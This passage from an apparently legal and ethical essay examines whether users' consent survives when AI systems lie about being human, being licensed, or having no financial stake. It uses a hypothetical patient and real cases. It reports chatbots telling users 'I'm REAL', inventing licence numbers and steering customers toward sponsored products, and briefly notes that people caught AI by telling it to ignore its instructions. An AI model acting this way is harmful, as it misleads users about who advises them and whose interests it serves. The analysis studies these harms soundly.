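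Whether buyers prefer a human or an AI depends on the setting. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites Farmer and Harding's finding that open signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product recommended by an AI than for one recommended by a human. But in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 259 participants were slightly more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI monitored ethical standards in manufacturing (average rating 4.88) than when a person did (4.53). People seem to care whether a human or a machine does a job when they think the two would do it differently. This fits the narrower reading of Marchegiani's argument better than the idea that AI status always matters.

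### Whether people can tell

Users often can't tell an AI from a person in text, so they can't rely on their own judgment to protect themselves. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had participants chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then choose the human. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. In a later version with 15-minute conversations, participants chose GPT-5 59% of the time. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made people better at identifying the human.

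These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. The most accurate participants typed nonsense or told the system to ignore its instructions, which people don't usually do when they think they are talking to a nurse. A user asking about a prescription is not usually on guard, and as Marchegiani points out, nobody can be expected to run a Turing test in every conversation.

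The models did much worse without a detailed persona. GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time when it had only basic instructions to convince the other person that it was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. If so, an AI that convincingly passes as human often depends on instructions that somebody chose to write, which makes it harder for an operator to call the deception an accident.

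Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, complicate that inference. They asked the model to write its own persona instructions and tested it in Finnish, expecting it to fail. Of 36 participants, 47% correctly identified the human in their final judgment, 44% chose the machine, and the rest were undecided. Participants who relied on language did especially badly, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. The researchers still asked the model to imitate a person, but they didn't need to know how to make it do so.

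People are better at recognizing AI in some settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human participants in group chats told people from machines with 72% accuracy, perhaps partly because the AI systems' messages were more than three times as long. Speech has also been easier to judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners took the best English voice system for a person 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers, though newer voice systems may have narrowed that gap. It would still be unreasonable to blame a user like Mara for believing what a text-based assistant told her.

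### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People post opinions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and invite others to argue against them. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that they had knowingly broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

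Researchers' AI software made more than a thousand comments on Reddit, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Its invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* adds that the software tailored its arguments to people's Reddit histories.

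By posting, the users invited strangers to reply, and they knew that most of those strangers would use pseudonyms. They had also asked for arguments that might change their minds, so a user who was persuaded can't complain that somebody tried to persuade her.

Nobody had asked them to take part in research, so they had given no consent for a lie to invalidate. This objection would be just as strong if graduate students had written every comment themselves and told the truth about their lives.

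The forum's users had not agreed to debate with machines either. The forum's rule gave them reason to expect human replies. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators as writing, "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI". The researchers had permission to comment only within the forum's rules, and they went beyond it, as the supermarket reporters did when they filmed in the stockroom.

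One reader responded to Retraction Watch that a comment's effect comes from its words, whoever wrote them. That is a fair point about arguments, which readers can judge for themselves, but not about testimony. If someone changes her mind about a protest movement because a Black man describes his experience of it, she is relying on him having had that experience. The story would be equally false if a white student had invented it. The false biographies were therefore a serious deception even apart from the use of AI, but being misled by one concerned reliance rather than consent.

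The university initially gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project's value and called its risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told reporters the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Big sis Billie

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a much more personal deception. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef, had suffered a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. An earlier version used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner, but this one was an invented woman.

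The chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the chatbot's name, Billie, beside a blue check mark like the one Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Bue told the chatbot about his stroke and said he was confused. It said it had romantic feelings for him and suggested meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, it answered "I'm REAL" and later gave him an address and door code in New York. He packed a bag, fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, and died three days later.

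Bue agreed to exchange messages and seems to have welcomed some of the attention, although he also suggested waiting until they had met. He thought he was confiding in a woman who was fond of him. If permission was needed to collect and use what he wrote, he had given it at most to Billie, who was fictional. He did not agree to a simulated romance, since he kept asking whether it was one. His choice to visit fails Marchegiani's intention test as clearly as boarding the wrong train does, because the woman he meant to visit did not exist.

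He relied on the chatbot's lie that it was real when he made the journey. The lie hid the danger that a confused man would reach Manhattan at night with nobody to meet him. But he fell on the way, hurrying to a station in the dark, and the lie did not hide that danger. So his family's strongest complaints are that the chatbot lied to him and that he died acting on the lie. His daughter told Horwitz that he would probably have been deterred if it had not claimed to be real.

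Meta would find it hard to call its chatbot Billie's claim to be real an isolated error. The company's more than 200 pages of internal standards did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or proposing meetings. Four months after Bue's death, Billie was still doing both in chats with a Reuters reporter. This doesn't prove that anyone at Meta knew about Bue, and the company declined to comment on his death.

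If his confusion had left him unable to make such decisions, any consent he gave would have been invalid even if the chatbot had been honest. No doctor had determined whether he could still make them, because the first available dementia screening was three months away.

### Mara and the false nurse

Mara's assistant poses as an unnamed nurse, not as anyone she knows, so she can't rely on the rules on impersonation. The effect of its claim to be human depends on what she is agreeing to.

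The lie about being human is most likely to invalidate Mara's permission to read her medical records. Letting someone read private records is a choice about who sees them, and Mara may have shared hers only because she expected a person to read them with some sympathy and discretion. If so, and if the operator wrote the nurse persona or knew that the assistant was using it, she has not validly permitted the access. But some patients would find software less embarrassing than a stranger. If Mara is one of them, or doesn't mind either way, her permission is still valid despite the lie.

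Her purchase of the supplement is at most voidable, because she knows which company is selling it. She may be able to cancel if her belief that the supposed nurse was human helped persuade her and was justified. The change of dose remains a matter of reliance, and a lie about being human makes it non-consensual only if the lie hides a danger the operator knows about.

The prescription orders are the least affected. Mara wants one order cancelled and another placed, and if the software does exactly that, she gets what she intended. The exception would be if she had agreed only on condition that a human checked the order before it went to the pharmacy.

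## AI that claims professional expertise

Mara's assistant claims to be a licensed nurse as well as a human being, and people let nurses do things they would not let a stranger do. In four cases since 1998, English judges have decided whether people validly consented to being touched by someone who had misled them about a medical qualification. A chatbot cannot touch anyone, and the four cases are not easy to reconcile, but they help to show what people lose when they rely on a false credential.

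### Richardson and Tabassum

Diana Richardson was a registered dentist until the General Dental Council suspended her in August 1996, but she went on treating patients. According to The Independent's *Suspended dentist did not assault her patients* (1998), the mother of two of them complained to the police because Richardson seemed to be under the influence of drink or drugs. The police then discovered the suspension, and prosecutors charged Richardson with six counts of assault. She pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that her fraud had invalidated the patients' consent.

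The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Prosecutors had argued that a dentist's identity includes her qualifications, so the patients were mistaken about who was treating them. The judges thought this defined "identity" too broadly, because every patient had known who she was. They called her conduct reprehensible and said it might well support a civil claim, but held that it was not an assault.

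The prosecution had chosen not to argue that the suspension changed the nature or quality of the treatment, so the judges did not rule on that. A summary of *Regina v Richardson* quotes them as saying that the nature of a patient's mistake matters in law, "not the reason why the mistake has been made". This is close to an awareness-first account of consent. If that account is right, a chatbot's accidental claim to be a doctor could affect a user's consent as much as a deliberate lie, although a criminal court would still have to consider what the defendant knew.

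Two years later, in *Regina v Navid Tabassum* (2000), the Court of Appeal accepted the argument that the Richardson prosecutors had not used. Tabassum, who taught computing, told several women that he was running a breast cancer survey for a database he planned to sell to doctors. He offered to show them how to examine their own breasts, and touched two of the women while doing so. He knew something about the disease. He had worked as a drug company representative and had once scored 86% in an exam largely about breast cancer, before failing another test badly and losing the job. But he had no medical qualifications or training in examining patients.

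There was no evidence that he had a sexual motive. The women said they had let him touch them only because they believed he had medical qualifications or training. The jury convicted him of indecently assaulting three of them, and the Court of Appeal agreed that they had not truly consented. The judges reasoned that the women had agreed to touching for medical purposes, so there was "consent to the nature of the act but not its quality".

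One of the women asked Tabassum twice whether he was a doctor, and he said no both times. She refused a breast examination but let him put a stethoscope under her bra because she thought he had trained at Christie's, a cancer hospital in Manchester. The court treated her consent as invalid, like the other women's. Telling the truth about one credential therefore does not make consent valid if it was based on a false impression about another. A chatbot that admits it is not a doctor but claims years of hospital training would raise the same problem.

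The court's reasoning has a gap. An unqualified man can still be trying to teach a woman how to find a lump, which is a medical purpose in the ordinary sense. The judges said his motive was irrelevant, so the touching was non-medical mainly because he lacked training. In *Richardson*, the court had refused to treat a false credential as a mistake about identity, but here it in effect treated one as a mistake about the act. Tabassum's barrister pointed out that, on this reasoning, a dentist in Richardson's position would be guilty if prosecuted again. The judges replied that Richardson's prosecutors had relied only on identity. That explains why the earlier decision did not bind them, but not why the suspended dentist's patients had consented and these women had not.

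### Melin and the importance of timing

The Court of Appeal considered deception about identity again in *R v Melin* (2019). Ormerod and Laird's 2020 update to their criminal law textbook, *Some significant cases since the 15th edition*, describes a man who gave cosmetic Botox injections without any medical qualification. Two women suffered serious injuries after their second injections. Both said he had claimed to be medically qualified and that they would have refused the injections otherwise.

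The judges held that a lie about being a doctor can void consent if being a doctor is an integral part of the person's identity. They distinguished *Richardson* because the defendant in that case was a qualified dentist who had been suspended, whereas this man was impersonating a doctor.

The judges upheld only one of the two convictions because of when the defendant had made the claim. He had told one woman about his supposed qualifications before her first treatment, but told the other only after hers. According to a digest by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, he told the second woman about 30 seconds before her second injection, and the judges doubted that this could have affected her decision. She had accepted the first injection without that assurance, which is good evidence that she did not need it for the second.

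### Alazawi

*Mohammad Alazawi v R*, which the Court of Appeal decided in July 2026, concerned a man who circumcised Muslim boys in their homes for about £100 each. English law does not require a doctor for a religious circumcision. Alazawi had learned the procedure from his father in Iraq, and said he had later assisted a doctor with thousands more circumcisions. Some of his flyers described him as a surgeon, which he blamed on the printer. The trial judge also found that he had signed for drugs as "Dr Alazawi".

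The trial judge gave the jury two ways to convict him of wounding. Under the first, the jurors could convict if they were sure that he had defrauded the parents and that the parents had consented "wholly or in part" because he assured them he was a doctor. They convicted him of seven woundings. In five of those cases, he was also convicted of defrauding the child's parents.

His lawyers accepted, at trial and on appeal, that fraud of this kind invalidated the parents' consent. So the judges did not have to decide whether being a doctor was integral to his identity, or whether a lie about it changed the nature or quality of the act. The case shows that an English jury can now convict on this basis, but it adds little to the reasoning behind the rule.

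The words "in part" also make reliance easier to prove than it would be under a but-for test. Suppose a couple are pleased to hear that the circumciser is a surgeon but would have booked him anyway because their cousin recommended him. They have relied partly on the lie, although it didn't change their decision. If the point had been contested, the defence might have argued that such partial reliance was not enough to turn a lawful procedure into a wounding.

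The second way to convict depended on how he had performed the circumcisions. The Court of Appeal thought it fair to compare him with a competent and careful circumciser who was not a doctor, rather than with a hospital surgeon, since the law allowed him to work without a surgeon's training. He still fell short of that standard because he had injected the boys with local anaesthetic, which he was not entitled to do. The judges upheld the convictions but cut his sentence from nine years to six, partly because the original total had counted the fraud twice.

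### What the English cases require

A false claim to belong to a profession can void consent to treatment if the patient agreed to be treated by a member of that profession. The claim must come before the patient agrees and must influence the decision. But a patient treated by a real professional has still consented, at least for the purposes of an assault charge, even if the professional hides having lost the right to practise.

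The exception for suspended professionals is hard to justify from the patient's side. Richardson and the man in *Melin* both presented themselves as entitled to do work they were not allowed to do. Richardson had trained as a dentist, while the man in *Melin* had never trained as a doctor, so the judges seem to have given more weight to training than to whether a regulator currently allowed the person to practise. But a regulator may suspend a dentist because her training is no longer enough to make her safe.

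This distinction does not fit software well. Software has never held a licence, so it resembles the impostor in *Melin*, but it may have at least as much medical knowledge as a suspended professional.

### An exaggerated record

American courts have considered real professionals who overstate their experience. In *Howard v. University of Medicine & Dentistry* (2002), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, Joseph Howard and his wife said that a neurosurgeon, Robert Heary, had told them he was board certified and had performed about sixty operations of the kind Howard needed a year for the previous eleven years. Heary testified before trial that he had not been certified at the time and had performed "a couple dozen" in his career. He denied making either claim to the Howards. Howard's wife said she had opposed the operation until she heard the claims. The operation failed, and Howard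 alleged that Heary's negligence had left him quadriplegic.

The court refused to let the couple sue separately for fraud. It also distinguished their case from battery, which covers operations without any consent and "ghost surgery", where someone other than the agreed surgeon operates. The judges cited an Alaskan decision that a person who falsely claims to be a doctor may commit battery by touching a patient, even to provide medical help. Heary, however, was a real surgeon and the one Howard had agreed to.

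Even so, the judges said that a serious lie about qualifications could "obviously" affect the validity of consent. They allowed Howard to bring a claim for lack of informed consent, which American courts treat as a kind of negligence. He would have to show that Heary's real level of experience substantially increased the risk of paralysis, and that a reasonable patient who knew this would not have consented. Howard's own preference for a certified surgeon would not be enough.

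Under *Howard*, a surgeon's lie about his experience matters only if it hides a danger. If a surgeon who had performed two dozen operations was as safe as one who had performed 660, his patient would have no claim of this kind, however much the patient cared about the number. By contrast, a patient who proves battery need not prove negligence or a bad result, and can recover at least nominal damages even if the operation went perfectly.

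If an AI system falsely claims a licence but gives excellent advice, a claim modelled on *Howard* would probably fail because the deception did not concern a risk. The user would also have difficulty relying on the rule for impostors, because the software never touched her.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI users can create characters with personalities for other people to talk to. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind the site. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

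The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether she could assess if medication might help, and she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

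The state wants a court order to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. It argues that Character.AI practises medicine by allowing a character to present itself as a licensed doctor while talking to the public. The company has answered earlier complaints about its characters by pointing to notices in its chats that they are fictional, so the effect of such notices is likely to matter here too.

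Pennsylvania's medical licensing statute lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that any individual was injured or that anyone's consent was invalid. This makes the case easier to bring, but a victory for the state would be little evidence of whether Emilie's users had agreed to anything. The investigator was testing the site, some other users were probably playing a game, and the 45,500 interactions do not show how many people believed her.

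A user can also stop role-playing partway through a conversation. Suppose an actor plays a surgeon in an interactive theatre show and boasts about his operations. If a woman in the front row develops chest pains and asks whether he is really a doctor, he can't say yes and excuse the answer as part of the show. When a user asks whether an AI system is licensed in her own state, it is often a sign that she too has stopped playing and wants a real answer before she decides what to do. If the system answers in character, it gives her a false answer when the truth is most likely to matter.

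The timing of the false claim also matters. People usually describe their symptoms before they ask about credentials. If a user tells a character about her depression and only then hears about the licence, *Melin* suggests that the false answer did not affect her decision to share what she had already written. The words "Doctor of psychiatry" appeared before the conversation with Emilie began, so a user could have relied on them from the first message.

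### Spotlight PA's test

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter chose ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, described invented symptoms to them and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites other than Character.AI (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when prompted.

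For some of these conversations, the reporter chose a ready-made character. Where necessary, the reporter wrote a description that would produce a doctor. The difference matters a great deal for consent. A man who writes "You are Dr Patel, a cardiologist" knows that he made Dr Patel up. If Dr Patel later supplies a licence number, the number is false, but the man is unlikely to have been tricked into thinking he is talking to a real cardiologist. Someone who finds the same character in a public list, with a photograph and thousands of earlier conversations, has much less reason to doubt it.

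The test is therefore better evidence about the systems than about their users. It shows that false licence claims like the one on Character.AI are not limited to one company or one badly written character. A model playing a doctor may invent the details a real doctor would have, including a licence number. After the state's suit and this publicity, an operator of such a site would find it harder to claim that it did not know this could happen.

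### Wrong advice without a false credential

Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in 2026 over ChatGPT's medical advice raised a problem that can occur even when a chatbot doesn't falsely claim to be licensed. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that it is software and not a doctor, then wrongly assures him that two medicines are safe together. He takes both and becomes ill. He was not misled about what was advising him, so his complaint is that he relied on a false statement and was hurt. A court would have to consider whether the company was careless or its product defective.

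A false credential can come with good advice. If Emilie tells a depressed user to see her doctor, and the user does so and recovers, the advice has not harmed her. She may still object that she described her private life to an AI that falsely claimed to be a psychiatrist.

Many disputes will involve both a false claim to a licence and bad advice. Believing the chatbot was licensed can explain why a user followed the advice instead of checking it, and so strengthen a claim about harm. But not every medical error by a chatbot is a failure of consent. When a licensed doctor gives wrong advice, the patient has usually still consented to the consultation.

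The harder cases involve implied credentials. Tabassum told the first woman that he was a breast cancer specialist, and he arrived with a stethoscope and what looked like a doctor's bag. He never told her he was a doctor, but the judges did not require those exact words. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a white coat in the profile picture, a name beginning with "Dr" or an offer to book a clinical assessment. Fluent medical prose is not enough, since encyclopedias also contain it.

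### Skill and accountability

If an AI system claims to be a nurse and its advice is as good as a nurse's, it is less obvious what is false about the claim. That depends partly on what people expect to learn from a licence.

AI systems have outperformed doctors on written cases for some time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that their diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Practising doctors, who had to work without books or colleagues, averaged 20%. This restriction severely handicapped the doctors, but the systems have also improved since.

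Language models have done less well in conversations with patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group using their usual sources. The models dated from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current systems know. They do show that knowing the answer is only one part of helping a patient. Another part, which a good nurse does, is noticing what the patient has left out and asking about it.

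A system's claim to be a nurse could therefore misstate its skill even if it would pass every nursing exam. Developers may well close this gap. If the system became as safe as a nurse in real conversations with patients, *Howard* would not help the user, because the false claim to a licence would not have hidden any extra risk.

The claim would still be false in other ways. A licensed professional answers to a regulator that can suspend her, as the General Dental Council suspended Richardson, or end her career. In some places she must be able to pay for her mistakes. New Jersey requires licensed doctors to carry malpractice insurance, a rule at issue in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *James R. Jarrell, et al. v. Richard A. Kaul, M.D., et al* (2015). She also owes her patients duties, including confidentiality.

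A company could provide some of the protections of a professional licence without holding one. It could buy insurance, promise confidentiality and accept legal responsibility for its software's advice. An injured user might then be better protected than the patient of a nurse with a small policy and no savings. But a licence also gives the nurse a reason of her own to refuse if her employer tells her to recommend a product she thinks is unsafe, because she could lose her livelihood. Software has no livelihood to lose, and the company that could be punished for the recommendation is the one that wants it made.

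As AI gets better at medicine, its false claim to hold a medical licence misleads users less about its skill and more about its accountability. People can reasonably care about accountability even when the advice is perfect. A woman may tell a nurse about an abortion, without knowing how skilled the nurse is, because the nurse could lose her job for repeating it.

The existing cases protect this interest poorly. Richardson's patients no longer had the assurance that her regulator considered her fit to practise, yet the court held that they had consented. The test in *Howard* concerns physical risk. Neither case involved access to private information. Accountability may be what a person mainly wants when granting that access, so a court could treat a false licence more seriously there without contradicting either decision.

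### Laws on false licences and AI therapy

California's law AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's bans on misusing healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits an AI system's advertising or functions from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

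Under the Californian law, an operator that lets its assistant call itself a registered nurse could be in breach even if every answer would satisfy a panel of nurses. This fits the view that a licence concerns more than skill. A regulator also does not have to find a particular user who was deceived, which is useful because most deceived users never discover it. However, a breach would not show that any given user's consent was invalid, because the user might not have noticed the title or cared about it.

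Several states go further and restrict AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, though the details of their laws differ. Illinois allows therapy to be offered to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it, but therapists may use AI for administrative work. A company therefore cannot comply with the Illinois rule just by having its chatbot disclose that it is software.

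Deception alone cannot justify a ban of this kind, because the ban also applies to people who are not deceived. A man who is too embarrassed to speak to a therapist might prefer a machine and understand its limits. His consent would be informed, but the company still could not offer him the service in Illinois. Supporters can argue that the ban protects people in crisis, who may be unable to judge any therapist well, human or machine. They can also argue that even if the company is honest, the patient has nobody to hold accountable. These arguments are about whether the service should be sold at all, and they would need different evidence from a claim that users are misled about it.

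California's approach addresses a deceived user's complaint more directly. She may still take advice from software, but the operator may not persuade her to take it by implying that it carries a nurse's authority.

### Mara and the false licence

The case that Mara's permission was invalid is strongest for her medical records. She may have let the assistant read them because a nurse has a professional duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence for breaching it. If so, the lie concerned who would see her records and under what obligations, which was a major part of what she was agreeing to. Even if the model knew as much as a nurse, the claim would still be false in this respect. If the operator wrote the claim into the assistant's instructions, or knew the assistant was making it, the operator does not have valid permission to read the records.

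The order of events could change this. If Mara connected her records on the first day, when the app described itself only as a health assistant, and the assistant first claimed to be a licensed nurse a week later, her original permission would be valid because the lie played no part in it. But access to records is ongoing, unlike an injection. If she was about to disconnect them and left them connected only because the assistant told her it was a licensed nurse, the operator should not rely on her permission from that point on.

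The false licence also gives Mara a stronger ground for cancelling the supplement purchase than the lie about being human does, because a nurse's recommendation is likely to persuade a reasonable customer to buy a health product. If it persuaded her, she should be able to cancel even if the supplement is exactly as described.

For the change of dose, the test is again whether the lie hid a danger that the operator knew about. Mara could have been more careful, since a registered nurse usually cannot change a prescription on her own. But few patients know the limits of a nurse's authority, and the operator should not benefit from Mara's ignorance.

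Her permission for the two prescription orders is still valid unless she gave it because she thought a nurse had checked that the new prescription was right for her.

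## AI that hides whose interests it serves

Mara's assistant also tells her that it has no stake in the supplement, although the operator takes a share of each sale. This lie hides a reason for the recommendation, not what the supplement is or who is selling it. A hidden motive is usually the weakest ground for calling consent invalid, because people rarely have a right to know why someone is dealing with them. The main exception is when one person has taken on the job of looking after another's interests.

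### Why motive is a weak ground

If a couple buy a cottage while secretly planning to knock it down for a car park, the sale is still valid as long as they never said otherwise, even if the seller loved the garden. People would have little privacy if they had to explain their motives to everyone they dealt with, and many could not do so accurately. A motive also usually makes no difference to what happens, since the seller transfers the cottage at the agreed price whatever the buyers want it for. Judges reasoned similarly that the eye clinic's visitors were not trespassers despite their hidden purpose, and that Benjamin Field's secret wish for Peter Farquhar's death did not change the act of drinking.

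Lying about a motive is harder to defend than keeping quiet about it. If the couple falsely say they want to raise children in the cottage, and the seller turns down a higher offer because of this, they got the house by lying. Bromwich and Millum would probably say that the lie controlled her decision, as Yadira's story about refugee children controlled Dashawn's. A motive can also show what someone will do with a permission. The man who photographed a garden for a property developer was hiding a plan for the photographs, and the owner had more reason to care about that plan than about his state of mind.

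*Monica v DPP*, the source of the English courts' close-connection test, shows how little weight criminal law gives even to a motive that is very important to the person deceived. In 1997 an environmental activist, known in the proceedings as Monica, had a six-month relationship with a man she knew as Jim Sutton. He was Andrew Boyling, a police officer whose superiors had ordered him to infiltrate her protest movement. She learned this from media reports in 2011. She said his apparent commitment to her beliefs had been central to her decision to start the relationship, and that she would never have done so if she had known the truth.

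Prosecutors declined to charge Boyling with rape, and the High Court upheld their decision. The judges found no case in which a deception so loosely connected to the sexual act had invalidated consent. Accepting Monica's argument would have criminalized a great deal of conduct that had never been a crime, and the judges thought only Parliament could do that.

Boyling's motive for the relationship is unclear. He joined the movement under a false name because of his orders, but the prosecution's lawyer thought a jury would find that he and Monica became lovers through mutual attraction. If he had slept with her to gather information, she would have had a better argument that he deceived her about the purpose of the act, although judges read that exception narrowly.

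The police had already accepted that such relationships were seriously wrong. In 2015 they settled claims by several other women, two of whom had been involved with Boyling, and apologised for "an abuse of police power". BBC News' *Undercover officer won't face prosecution over relationship* reports that the force later dismissed Boyling. So someone can have a strong complaint about a hidden motive even if a criminal court treats her consent as valid.

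### Moore and the doctor's second interest

A patient relies on her doctor to judge what is good for her, so she has more reason to ask about his motives than a house seller has to ask about a buyer's. The leading American case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990).

John Moore had leukaemia. In October 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, advised him to have his spleen removed, and Moore signed a consent form. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to Moore's care. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle for follow-up visits, where Golde took samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde told him that the samples were necessary for his health and had to be taken at UCLA. When Moore asked whether they had any commercial value,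 Golde and his colleagues said no. Yet by 1979 Golde was working towards a patent on a cell line grown from Moore's cells, and he later acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that paid for access to the cells.

The judges assumed that these allegations were true to decide whether Moore could sue, and held that he could. A doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest, whether research or financial, that is unrelated to the patient's health and may affect his medical judgment. If he doesn't, the patient can sue for lack of informed consent or for breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty to act for another person's benefit.

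Moore did not have to show that the operation was unnecessary. Doctors weigh the benefits of a treatment against its risks, and one who also wants a tissue sample may, perhaps unconsciously, favour a procedure that supplies it. Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not affect the patient. The court accepted this only for a doctor who did not have the research in mind when he recommended the procedure. Moore had no claim over his first blood tests because he had not alleged that Golde had planned the research by then.

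Moore would have had difficulty proving that he would have refused the operation, since few people would keep a diseased spleen to avoid helping a researcher. Justice Broussard, in a separate Supreme Court of California opinion, wrote that Moore could also recover by showing that he would have refused some of the later procedures. Refusal is more plausible for those procedures, when he was flying in to give samples, than for the operation, when he feared for his life.

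The court applied this duty narrowly. The university, its researcher and the companies were not Moore's doctors, so they owed him no fiduciary duty of their own, although they might be liable for what Golde did. A business that makes money from a patient's trust in someone else does not automatically owe the patient a fiduciary duty.

### Salesperson or fiduciary

A shoe salesman must not lie about the shoes, but his customers know he wants to make a sale and don't expect him to send them to a cheaper shop. A fiduciary, by contrast, has to put the other person first, disclose conflicts of interest and remove them where possible. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that interest.

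In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies can be fiduciaries for the people who use their AI assistants. The duties fall on whichever company controls the relevant feature, so a developer and an operator can share them. These companies decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users rely on those decisions more as they share more about themselves, but cannot inspect them.

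Lange accepts that power and dependence are not enough to create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have power over staff who depend on them without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake to act in someone's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. A company can make this undertaking through the design of its product. If it builds an assistant to advise or comfort people, and the assistant comes across as attentive and concerned for them, the company has invited their reliance, and its terms of service cannot necessarily undo that. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant is meant for sensitive advice, encourages personal disclosures and is designed for long-term use. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months can meet all these conditions.

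The company then owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty and candour matter most when motives are hidden. The company must not put its own interests ahead of the user's when it designs the assistant, and it must tell her what she needs to know to protect herself.

A sceptic can object that attentiveness is poor evidence of an undertaking, since good salespeople also remember their customers' children and ask about their holidays. Many users also know that a free app has to make money somehow. Some legal theorists regard fiduciary duties as only the terms two parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, a company could argue that its users would have accepted commissions in return for a free service. Lange leaves that dispute open.

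The legal scholars Khan and Pozen object to broader proposals to make online platforms fiduciaries. They doubt that the duties fit businesses with built-in conflicts of interest or that anyone could enforce them at scale, and they worry that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the argument to extended use of assistants, and to how companies organise themselves rather than what individual users can claim in court. This makes the proposal easier to defend but less useful to someone like Mara. A company could breach its duty of loyalty without invalidating her consent.

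Whether an assistant is more like a salesperson or a fiduciary depends on what it offers to do. A camping shop's chatbot that helps customers find a tent is a salesperson, even if the shop calls it an assistant. Mara's assistant reads her medical records and advises her on her dose, which makes it much more like a doctor. It would be strange if the operator owed her disinterested advice about the dose but could secretly take payment to shape its advice about a supplement in the same conversation. This is a moral argument, and *Moore* supports it only partly because the court did not extend the doctor's duty to the businesses he worked with.

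Whether the operator is a fiduciary matters most when the assistant doesn't mention any financial stake. If the assistant falsely denies having one, the operator has a legal problem even if it is only a seller.

### Commissions and instructions

A commission gives the operator a reason to favour a product, but it may not affect what the model recommends. If nobody trained or instructed the model to prefer the supplement, the recommendation might be the same without the commission. This weakens the worry in *Moore* that an outside interest may have distorted the doctor's judgment, although the statement about having no stake is still misleading. An operator can also tell a model to favour a product when no outside company is paying, for instance because the operator owns the brand. In that case, the instruction is evidence of steering.

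Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily models follow such instructions. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and encouraged them to favour certain airlines, but did not strictly require it. The models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

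Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is less useful than the general finding that a mild instruction was often enough to make a model recommend the expensive flight.

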